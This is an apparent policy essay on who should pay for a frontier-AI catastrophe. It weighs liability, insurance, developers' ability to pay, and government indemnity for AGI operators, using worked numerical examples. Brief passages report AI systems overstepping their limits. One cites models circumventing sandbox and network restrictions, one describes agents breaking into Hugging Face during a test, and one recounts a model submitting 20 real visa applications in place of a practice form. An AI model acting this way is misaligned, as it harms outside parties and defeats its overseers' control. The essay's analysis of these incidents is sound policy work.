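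Weil's central answer is that regulators don't know what to require. They can make every company adopt an established precaution, but nobody has established how to make very capable AI systems reliable. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires. He would deal with overconfident developers by requiring insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to be satisfied. This depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, which Schwarcz and Wolff deny.

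He also argues that regulators face the same estimation problem as juries, and face it earlier. This is only partly right, because regulators can work with much vaguer estimates when a precaution is cheap. Suppose a regulator is considering a $10 million test that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The test is worth requiring whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, because the expected saving is $500 million or $50 million. A court setting punitive damages would have to choose between $1 billion and $100 million. The case for liability is better where precautions are costly or have not yet been invented.

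The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary, and van der Merwe and colleagues want legislatures to make tort law more effective. They would also be wary of a liability shield for companies that comply with regulations, since it would reduce the incentive to exceed the requirements.

### An indemnity with a price

Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as an example of how a legislature can reshape liability, but Weil thinks it is a poor model for AI. He argues that the public can reasonably bear the largest nuclear risks only if regulators know how to keep reactors safe, and that AI developers should bear the largest AI risks themselves or through private insurers.

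Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the state would still indemnify developers, but they would have to buy the indemnity for each large training run, at a fee that reflected the risk of disaster. Nuclear reactor owners also once paid the government for indemnity, but their fee was a fixed sum for each unit of a reactor's maximum power, so they could reduce it by building smaller reactors but not by running them more carefully.

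The difference is easy to see for the $10 billion firm. In millions of dollars a year:

| Terms | Fee | Care | Annual risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | 0 | 69 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Free first-dollar indemnity | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2,000 |
| First-dollar indemnity for a fixed fee | 100 | 0 | 2% | 2,000 |
| First-dollar indemnity for a fee equal to expected harm | 100 | 300 | 0.1% | 100 |

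The firm pays $100 million under both kinds of fee and owes no damages under either. It would gain nothing from spending on care under the fixed fee, but under the risk-based fee it would owe $2 billion if it took no care, so it spends $300 million on care. An indemnity need not weaken the incentive to take care if the fee falls as the risk falls. If the fee fell by only a tenth as much as expected harm did, the firm would spend $69 million on care, the same as with no indemnity.

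Somebody therefore has to measure the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, every year and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. To stop developers from understating the risk to lower their own fees, each developer's answers could be left out of the calculation of its fee.

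The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong. Before Fukushima, regulators and judges largely shared TEPCO's view of the tsunami risk, so an honest survey of them would have produced a low fee. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training. This has nearly the same fault he finds in the nuclear fees, because two developers with equally large models would pay the same amount unless the experts knew enough to set a separate fee for each.

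He would spend the revenue on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Under quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, with the state adding $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the state would add nothing. The state would back projects that many developers found useful, but it would have to stop a single donor from posing as several.

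Charging in advance would give the developer a reason to prevent even a catastrophe that would destroy the state, an advantage no other scheme fully shares. After such a catastrophe, no insurer or government could pay and no court could collect. The indemnity would therefore be worthless for these risks, and the scheme would amount to a tax on creating them.

A free indemnity gives up these possibilities as well as the existing threat of damages. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argues that insurance probably will not work without liability behind it. A firm whose damages the state pays has nothing to insure, and its rivals would have no shortfall to cover. If the indemnity followed the terms that nuclear contractors get, courts could not award punitive damages against the firm either. In the earlier comparison,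 a free indemnity added no expected harm at a $5 billion firm, because the firm would take no care anyway. With compulsory insurance and an insurer that could observe its care, the same firm would spend $300 million on care. Compared with that alternative, the free indemnity adds $1.9 billion a year in expected harm.

That figure matters only if lawmakers would otherwise have adopted such a scheme and made it work. A risk-based fee could also fail when the operator is a government contractor. If the contract made the fee a reimbursable cost, the government would be paying its own fee, and the operator could ignore it.

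## Whether frontier AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

Step (2) of the argument is that catastrophic harm far exceeds what operators have. Whether this is true of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, depends on the company and the size of the catastrophe. For at least one of them, the answer has changed since 2025.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asked whether each developer could bear a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most insurance any company can buy, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several policies can get perhaps $20 billion of coverage.

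His financial data date from mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, so he thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt any of them. It would probably have bankrupted start-ups such as Mistral, with yearly revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, with about $100 million. He put Anthropic in the same group, though he thought it was the most likely of them to raise more money in time. He was unsure about OpenAI because its investors might either rescue it or rush to sell. He thought xAI was safer because it controlled a large supercomputer and Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But shareholders aren't liable for their company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company.

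Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main distortion. Twenty billion dollars is small compared with the assets of most of the important companies. His gut feeling is that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for customers influences them more, because a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before any accident. Their beliefs matter too. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and someone who keeps building at those odds is probably not thinking much about a $20 billion judgment.

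The thought experiment about Altman and Musk is weaker than it looks, because requiring a company to hold $20 billion in cash does not raise the stakes if it already has more than that to lose. The model therefore also predicts no change in the company's conduct. A better test of whether damages matter would ask what the two men would do if someone else promised to pay the damages.

### What the developers have now

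Investors value the three largest start-ups in Trout's test far more highly than they did in mid-2025.

| Company | Valuation in mid-2025 ($ billion) | Valuation in late 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 | 2,000 |
| OpenAI | 300 | 1,250 |
| xAI | 80 | now part of SpaceX, worth 1,770 at its June listing |

The figure for SpaceX, which covers its rockets and satellites as well, comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

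Anthropic has published the most about its finances, because it went public in November. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The total, ignoring any spending since September, is about $211 billion, more than ten times the liability that Trout thought would probably bankrupt it. Even before the sale, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Amazon held less, though they own far more in data centres and other property.

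Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but nearly all of it was an accounting charge, so the loss doesn't show that the company couldn't pay damages. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operations lost only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

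Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a much bigger threat to victims' chances of being compensated. They came to $895.4 billion at the end of September, with $69.8 billion of that due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic can cancel a SpaceX contract worth up to $120.5 billion at 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But it must pay Google and Amazon at least $224 billion between them whether or not it uses their computers. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)).

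Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is 1.5 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can pay if its revenue grows as quickly as it hopes. If it doesn't, the $211 billion will gradually go to suppliers, and the company might have much less cash to cover an accident in 2029 than it has today. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its liquidity and make default more likely (NDTV Profit). Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Zvi.

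Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, because it has filed its prospectus confidentially and postponed its listing until next year. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could raise $20 billion by selling less than 2% of the company. SpaceX raised $86 billion in June, though it will spend some of that on rockets.

### When market value can pay victims

Anthropic's market value is nearly ten times its cash, and most of that value depends on the profits investors expect. Those expectations can change quickly even without an accident. Before the listing, some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing details of the company's finances, and on the first day of trading buyers valued the company at about $2 trillion again.

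Suppose a company worth $2 trillion causes $500 billion of harm, and its customers stay. It can sell new shares amounting to a quarter of the company and pay the victims in full. The existing shareholders then bear the whole $500 billion, as tort liability is meant to ensure. BP was similarly able to pay for the Deepwater Horizon blowout because its other oil fields kept earning money.

An AI developer may be less lucky, because its products mostly depend on a few closely related models. If one of them causes a disaster, the government might order all of them shut down. Suppose this happens to a company with Anthropic's $211 billion in cash, after an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The cash would cover the harm, but the company now has no revenue and cannot honour its computing contracts. Suppose its suppliers claim only $300 billion in damages, because they can rent their computers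 to somebody else. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid from it first, and victims ordinarily share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Even with no secured lenders, $211 billion has to cover $400 billion of claims, so each creditor gets about 53 cents on the dollar and the victims collect about $53 billion.

A developer would have few other assets to sell. Anthropic leases much of its hardware, so the owners would take it back. After a disaster, the models might have no buyers or be too dangerous to sell, and the staff could leave for rivals because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

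Liability adds to the shareholders' incentive to take care only if the company would survive the catastrophe. When it survives, liability costs them $500 billion, and a first-dollar indemnity would remove that entire loss. When the company is shut down, the suppliers' claims alone exceed its cash, so the shareholders lose everything whether or not any victim sues. The prospect of losing a $2 trillion business still gives them a strong reason to take care, and an indemnity would not weaken it. The indemnity would pay the victims in full and raise what the suppliers recover from 53 cents on the dollar to 70.

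The suppliers have their own reason to monitor Anthropic, much as lenders had reason to monitor borrowers after the Apex ruling. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and compete with it, so they know more about its work than most lenders know about a borrower's. It is unclear whether they would use their contracts to demand precautions.

A large group can also run its models in a subsidiary, as other groups do with hazardous plants. If SpaceX's AI business were at fault for an accident, victims might then be unable to collect from the rocket business. This protection is weaker when the parent's own engineers trained the model, just as parents remain liable under *Bestfoods* for plants they ran themselves.

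### What insurance would add

According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 generally expected developers' existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing facts or copying somebody's work. Few of those policies mentioned AI, so developers were relying on general cover for professional errors, injuries and cyber incidents, and on courts' tendency to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

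That cover would pay for little of the damage in a catastrophe. Policies limit what the insurer pays for any one error. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million for a data breach, even if it affects 100,000 customers who bring 50 lawsuits. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly also exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would leave developers uninsured for several of the ways people expect AI to cause a disaster.

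Insurers are now withdrawing some of the general cover as well. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it but does not add it to every policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Exclusions can spread quickly, though, because many American insurers use standard forms drafted by Verisk, which was preparing AI exclusions in late 2025.

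New policies written for AI fill only part of the gap. Some cover a single named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those the buyer cannot explain. Read strictly, that excludes every frontier model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) is mainly about businesses that want to use AI. Insurers' retreat also affects developers, because a business whose own insurer will not pay has more reason to sue the company that built the model.

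Anthropic has already lost $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Sellers adds that the company has uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other people's losses without limit. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophe, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Trout's figures support this, since all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover hurricanes and car crashes.

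### From $1 billion to a harm nobody survives

The table shows what each company could pay, divided by the harm. A figure below 1 means the company is judgment-proof. The start-up is hypothetical, and $300 billion is a round number for the net assets of a company like Alphabet or Microsoft.

| Harm | Start-up with $500 million | Anthropic with $211 billion | Large technology company with $300 billion |
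|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 211 | 300 |
| $20 billion | 0.025 | 11 | 15 |
| $100 billion | 0.005 | 2.1 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0005 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| $10 trillion | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

All these ratios hold only if the company stays in business or has no other creditors. In the shutdown described above, Anthropic would have paid victims only about half of what it owed them, despite its ratio of 2.1.

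Legislators in California and New York have used $1 billion of damage as one threshold for catastrophic harm from AI. Large developers could pay that much (Anthropic's copyright settlement was larger), so they are not judgment-proof against harm of that size, and premise (2) is false of them. A small start-up could still fail to pay, so a law with this threshold applies to some companies that liability fully deters and others that it may not deter at all.

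Anthropic and the large technology companies could also pay for harm in the tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI and SpaceX probably could if their investors kept funding them. Anthropic only recently became able to pay this much. Trout expected start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic has gone from the first to the second in about sixteen months. A collapse in AI valuations, or a few years of disappointing revenue, could make it judgment-proof again.

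If the harm is $1 trillion, every developer is judgment-proof on its present assets. A company with $211 billion still has a great deal to lose, though, even if the five-step argument should be strongest here. If the accident in the running example, with its 2% annual risk, caused $1 trillion in harm instead of $100 billion, a company that could pay in full would spend $530 million a year on care and cut the risk to 0.01%. Anthropic would spend $374 million and cut it to just under 0.05%. That is nearly five times the risk it should leave, but still a small fraction of the original 2%. A first-dollar indemnity would bring the risk back to 2% and add about $19.5 billion a year in expected harm, ten times the increase for any firm when the harm was $100 billion.

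Step (3), that damages give a judgment-proof firm little reason for care, therefore fails for a company this rich, at least on these assumptions. The step is more plausible if a catastrophe is very unlikely even without precautions. Suppose the risk without any care were one in 5,000 a year. Anthropic's expected damages would be $42 million, too little to justify the first precaution, so an indemnity would not change how much care it took. A company that could pay the full trillion would still halve the risk. Whether damages deter Anthropic therefore depends on both how much it could pay and the probability of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously.

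Damages cannot deter human extinction or any other harm that leaves no court to award them. Zvi applies this point to investors, noting that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Liability may still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout argues that preventing lesser catastrophes should help prevent existential ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. If he is right, an indemnity that made developers careless about a $20 billion accident would also make extinction somewhat more likely.

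### Proving fault and causation

Even a company with $211 billion would pay no damages if its victims could not prove their case. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A claim for damages ordinarily requires that someone has been injured, so one brought before a catastrophe could fail even if the allegation is true.

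After a catastrophe, the cause of the injury might not be obvious, even though the injury itself would be. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and a few of the attempts succeeded. To win a negligence suit, a breached organisation would have to show that the hackers got in with Claude's help and that Anthropic should have stopped them. It might also have to show that the hackers would not have succeeded with another company's model. Anthropic would hold most of the evidence and could argue that the hackers were to blame.

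Fault is hard to prove because nobody has settled what due care requires of a developer. Anthropic's disclosures could help either side. Anthropic reports that its models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", which would help a victim show that the company knew of the danger. It also says that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Its lawyers could use this to argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident, and the victim's lawyers could answer that the company should then not have released the model. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove fault but would still have to prove causation.

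Some accidents would be easier to trace. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no outside hacker had directed them, and OpenAI's own records tied the attack to its test. A catastrophe of that kind might leave little doubt about the cause if the records survived.

For a rich developer, the chance of escaping liability can matter more than the size of its assets. In the running example, a company with $211 billion can pay for the whole $100 billion accident. But if victims have only a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, the company takes no more care than the firm with $10 billion, and leaves the risk of an accident at 1% instead of 0.1%. If their chance is one in twenty or less, it spends nothing on care.

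## Whether indemnifying an AGI operator weakens accountability

Victims of an AI catastrophe might fail to prove their case, or a legislature could stop them from bringing one. In 2026, Illinois considered a bill that would often have barred such suits.

### The dispute over liability shields

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, brought about in one of two ways. Either a frontier model had helped somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model had acted with no meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime if a person did it.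 Victims of a human hacker who used a model as a tool would have kept their claims.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for recklessness. But the other conditions were easy to meet. A developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until it released the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for dangers and what it might do about them, but the developer chose the tests and decided how much risk was acceptable. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the results.

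Under the bill's $1 billion threshold, a developer would have paid for all of a $900 million accident and none of a $1.1 billion one. After an accident near the threshold, the developer would therefore have had reason to argue that the harm was worse than the victims claimed. Under an excess indemnity, the operator still pays for harm up to the threshold. The shield would also have protected companies that could afford to pay. Anthropic has $211 billion in cash, more than two hundred times the threshold, so the bill can't be defended on the grounds that Anthropic is judgment-proof against harm of that size.

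The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026). On May 22 it sent the bill back to its original committee without having voted on it.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI laboratories a federal shield. Pringle quotes him as saying that the administration could not absolve the laboratories and announce that "the government's going to take responsibility". Bessent rejected both a shield, which would absolve the laboratories, and an indemnity, under which the government would pay the damages, without distinguishing them. He was talking about laboratories that build AI for themselves, so his refusal does not settle what the government would promise a company that works for it.

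In November, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, recommended a different kind of relief, but news reports disagree about who would get it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story, reports that members discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force urged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg, cites an official who asked not to be named and describes 12 months of relief meant to encourage AI companies to report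 incidents.

All three accounts concern what regulators do. A regulator can drop its own case against a company, but it ordinarily can't cancel a victim's claim or pay the company's damages. The relief is therefore neither a liability shield in the sense of SB 3444 nor an indemnity. If Geller and Reuters are right about who would get the relief, most of those companies are themselves victims of AI attacks.

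Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Several other federal proposals deal with when the government could stop a dangerous model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* summarises three of them and mentions no change in who pays damages.

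### Three operators with the same indemnity

No AGI operator is publicly known to have a government indemnity, so the account here of how one would work is inferred from nuclear and defense contracts. The figures below are inferred from the running example, in which an accident does $100 billion of harm and has a 2% chance of happening each year if the operator takes no care.

Suppose the state hires a developer that has $211 billion to run an AGI project and gives it a first-dollar indemnity for that work alone. Without the indemnity, the developer could pay the full damages from an accident, so it would spend $300 million a year on care and keep the risk at 0.1%. With the indemnity, it would pay no damages, so liability would give it no reason to spend on care, and the risk would be 2%.

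The indemnity does much less damage if the same precautions also protect the developer's commercial business. Suppose the developer's commercial models could cause a second accident, equally costly and equally likely, and every dollar spent on care reduces both risks. Without an indemnity, the developer spends $369 million and keeps each risk at 0.05%. If the state agrees to pay the damages from its own project, the developer must still pay for a commercial accident, so it spends $300 million and each risk doubles to 0.1%. The extra expected harm is $100 million a year instead of $1.9 billion, and half of it comes from the commercial models, which the indemnity doesn't cover. A classified project with its own computers and staff would probably share fewer precautions with the commercial business than an ordinary government contract would.

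The developer might still be careful for fear of losing its whole business, but a government that commissioned the project might want to keep the company running. If the project was secret, the company's other customers might never learn who was to blame.

A start-up with $500 million takes no precautions against the catastrophe, with or without an indemnity, because its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Step (5) of the argument, that an indemnity removes little incentive, is therefore true of the catastrophe but not of the smaller accident in the earlier example. That accident does $1 billion of harm and has a 10% annual chance of happening if the start-up takes no precautions. With $500 million to lose, the start-up spends about $16 million a year on precautions and cuts the chance to 2%. A first-dollar indemnity would bring it back to 10% and add $80 million a year in expected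 harm, while an excess indemnity covering only losses above $500 million would add none.

The start-up's owners may also stand to lose more than the value of its assets. If investors value the company at $20 billion and an accident would wipe out that value, the owners have a reason to spend $139 million a year to cut the risk of the catastrophe to 0.5%. An indemnity that kept the company in business would remove that reason.

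An indemnity can also weaken the incentives of the start-up's suppliers. Suppose a rich cloud company rents the start-up its computers, and victims would have a one-in-five chance of making it pay for the whole accident. Its expected liability for an accident would be $20 billion, so it would gain by paying for $139 million of precautions and insisting that the start-up adopt them. It would lose this incentive if the state promised to pay. The nuclear indemnity covers anyone who may be liable, but even an indemnity that named only the start-up would have this effect, because victims whom the state had paid in full would have nothing left to claim from the cloud company. To preserve suppliers' incentives, the state would need a right to recover its money from them.

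The third operator is a company that a parent has set up only to run a government-owned AGI project. It has $50 million in assets, and an accident would also cost it $1 billion in future fees. As at many nuclear sites, the state pays for precautions, and each dollar it spends on them delays the work enough to cost the company five cents in fees. The company has the state spend about $143 million a year, and the risk of an accident is 0.48%. A first-dollar indemnity protects the $50 million, but the company is careful almost entirely because of its fees, so the spending falls only to $139 million and the risk rises only to 0.5%.

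The indemnity would matter more if the parent had guaranteed the company's debts. Suppose the company and its parent are together liable for up to $4 billion in damages. Counting the fees, they have $5 billion at stake, so the company chooses the ideal $300 million of precautions. A first-dollar indemnity would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, whereas an excess indemnity above $4 billion would leave it at 0.1% and still pay the victims in full. A parent guarantee of the whole $100 billion would be too large, because the company would spend about $600 million of the government's money a year on precautions, twice the ideal amount.

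| Operator | Annual risk without indemnity | Annual risk with first-dollar indemnity | Extra expected harm ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich developer, separate precautions for the state's project | 0.1% | 2% | 1,900 |
| Rich developer, precautions shared with its commercial business | 0.05% for each accident | 0.1% for each accident | 100 |
| Start-up with $500 million | 2% | 2% | 0 |
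| Start-up worth $20 billion that the indemnity would save | 0.5% | 2% | 1,500 |
| Single-purpose company, no guarantee | 0.48% | 0.5% | 24 |
| Single-purpose company, $4 billion guarantee | 0.1% | 0.5% | 400 |

The five-step argument works best for the single-purpose company without a guarantee and for the poorly funded start-up. But the state chooses whom to hire and whether to demand a guarantee. If it hires a company with almost no assets, it can't reasonably defend the indemnity by arguing that the company had almost nothing to lose.

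### What lawsuits do besides deter

An operator is accountable if others can make it explain its conduct, judge that conduct and impose consequences. Even if the threat of damages would not have made an operator more careful, a lawsuit might still get victims paid, bring out evidence, establish who was at fault and expose what the state had ordered. A complete shield from liability ends the lawsuit and everything that depends on it, but an indemnity need not do so if victims can sue in open court.

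The indemnity helps compensate victims. If the single-purpose company had no guarantee and no indemnity, victims would collect five cents for every $100 of harm. They would collect the full $100 with an unlimited indemnity, and about $14 with a ceiling like the one for nuclear contractors. Philosophers who see tort as a way to redress wrongs might object that taxpayers' money does not redress the wrong, because the wrongdoer has not paid, though most victims would probably still prefer to have the money.

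Lawsuits also bring out evidence that reporting rules miss. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent AI break-ins only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. A victim who sues can demand a developer's internal documents whether or not a reporting law applies.

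Nobody sues over an incident that does no harm, even if it is a useful warning. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, so there was no victim to bring a case, and the public found out because Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. Outside auditors might find such incidents sooner. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House each agreed to hire one by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

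A first-dollar indemnity makes a public finding of fault less likely, even when victims can sue. The operator loses nothing by settling, and the state may prefer a quick settlement to a trial about its own project. The government can still order an investigation. For example, most settlements after the explosion in West, Texas, are confidential, and the fullest account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. However, a government board is less independent than a court when the government directed the work.

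Suing the operator of a state-run AGI project might be the only way to bring officials' decisions before a judge, since federal law restricts suits against the government. Liability can also give an operator a reason to refuse a dangerous order. A rich developer that would have to pay $100 billion for an accident has good reason to object when an official tells it to skip a test, but less reason if the government has promised to pay. Liability gives a company with $50 million little reason to object even without that promise, though the company might fear losing its fees.

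Secrecy can defeat a suit that the law allows. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows then settled. Their families obtained the report about half a century later. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and they argued that it contained no military secrets. The widows had received compensation without seeing the evidence or getting a finding of fault, and an indemnified AGI operator could compensate its victims in the same way.

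Courts sometimes shield contractors without any statute. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit over a Marine co-pilot's death that blamed the design of his helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any danger that only the maker knew about. An AGI contractor could try the same defense. It might fail, because nobody can write a precise specification of how a trained model will behave. If it succeeded, the operator would owe its victims nothing, so an indemnity that covers what the operator owes would pay them nothing. A state that wants victims to be paid would therefore have to require the operator to waive such defenses, as nuclear operators must after the most serious accidents.

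### Whether capable operators would refuse the work

The strongest practical reason to indemnify operators is that the best ones might otherwise refuse the work. Nuclear contractors have said this for decades. The claim is less convincing for AI, because the leading developers already build the most capable models without indemnity. Anthropic, for example, continued building models after warning investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

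A developer takes risks in its own business because it hopes for enormous profits, but for government work the state would offer it only a fee. In the running example, the rich developer with separate precautions would spend $300 million a year on care and expect to pay another $100 million in damages, so it should want at least $400 million a year on top of its other costs. The state could pay that. If the state gave a free first-dollar indemnity instead, taxpayers could expect to pay $2 billion a year in damages, although the indemnity looks cheaper because the state pays nothing at first.

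The developer's directors might still refuse to risk nearly half the company's cash on one contract, whatever the average loss. The state could then offer to pay damages above $20 billion. The developer would spend $139 million on care and expect to pay $100 million in damages, so its extra fee would be $239 million. Taxpayers could expect to pay another $400 million a year towards accidents. Their total cost would be $639 million, more than the $400 million without an indemnity but less than a third of the cost of covering all damages.

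Indemnifying the start-up seems easier to justify, because it helps victims a great deal and removes almost no deterrent. But by hiring the start-up, the state has already accepted a 2% risk, twenty times the 0.1% risk that a rich developer without an indemnity would run. An indemnity could also draw in a company that would otherwise have stayed out of the business, because partners and lenders are more willing to deal with a company whose damages the state will pay.

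The universities that run nuclear laboratories praised their indemnity for letting them take on riskier research. With AGI, that added risk would be one of critics' main worries. An operator and the officials who hired it may both want fast results, and the people who would be near an accident have no part in the negotiation. The government would have to pay if something went wrong, but perhaps only after those officials had left.

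### Terms that would leave the operator something to lose

A state that offers an indemnity can attach conditions. The table gives the annual risk of the $100 billion accident under four sets of terms. The rich developer takes separate precautions for the state's project, and the single-purpose company has no guarantee from its parent.

| Terms | Rich developer | Start-up with $500 million | Single-purpose company |
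|---|---|---|---|
| First-dollar indemnity, no conditions | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| State pays only above $10 billion | 1% | 2% | 0.48% |
| State recovers its payments if care was below $50 million a year | 1.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Operator must return $1 billion of past fees | 2% | 2% | 0.25% |

Making the operator bear a fixed amount works only if it has the money. For the rich developer, once the amount is above $5 billion, each doubling halves the risk. Nuclear contractors bear nothing, so their contracts don't help in choosing the amount. A rich developer could also avoid a high amount by doing the work through a subsidiary, so the state would have to require a guarantee from the parent company.

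In the third row, spending less than $50 million a year on care counts as recklessness. The rich developer spends exactly $50 million, because that frees it from any repayment. It would have spent $300 million without the indemnity, so a recklessness clause is a poor replacement for ordinary liability, though much better than nothing. The start-up ignores the clause, since $50 million of care costs more than the $10 million a year it would expect to repay.

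If the indemnity simply excluded recklessness, victims of a reckless single-purpose company could collect only its $50 million, so they would have a reason to argue in court that the company had been merely negligent. It is better for the state to pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the company. Recklessness usually requires that the operator knew of the danger, which gives the operator a reason not to look for it. The contract could avoid this by listing tests that the operator must run and treating any failure to run them as reckless.

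Taking back fees affects the single-purpose company's precautions most, because the state pays for them and a modest loss is enough to make the company want them. It doesn't affect the rich developer's precautions, because losing $1 billion is too small a threat to justify even the first one. The single-purpose company may already have passed its fees on to its parent, so the state should hold part of each year's fee in a separate account for several years. The state must also refuse to reimburse the company for any fee it forfeits.

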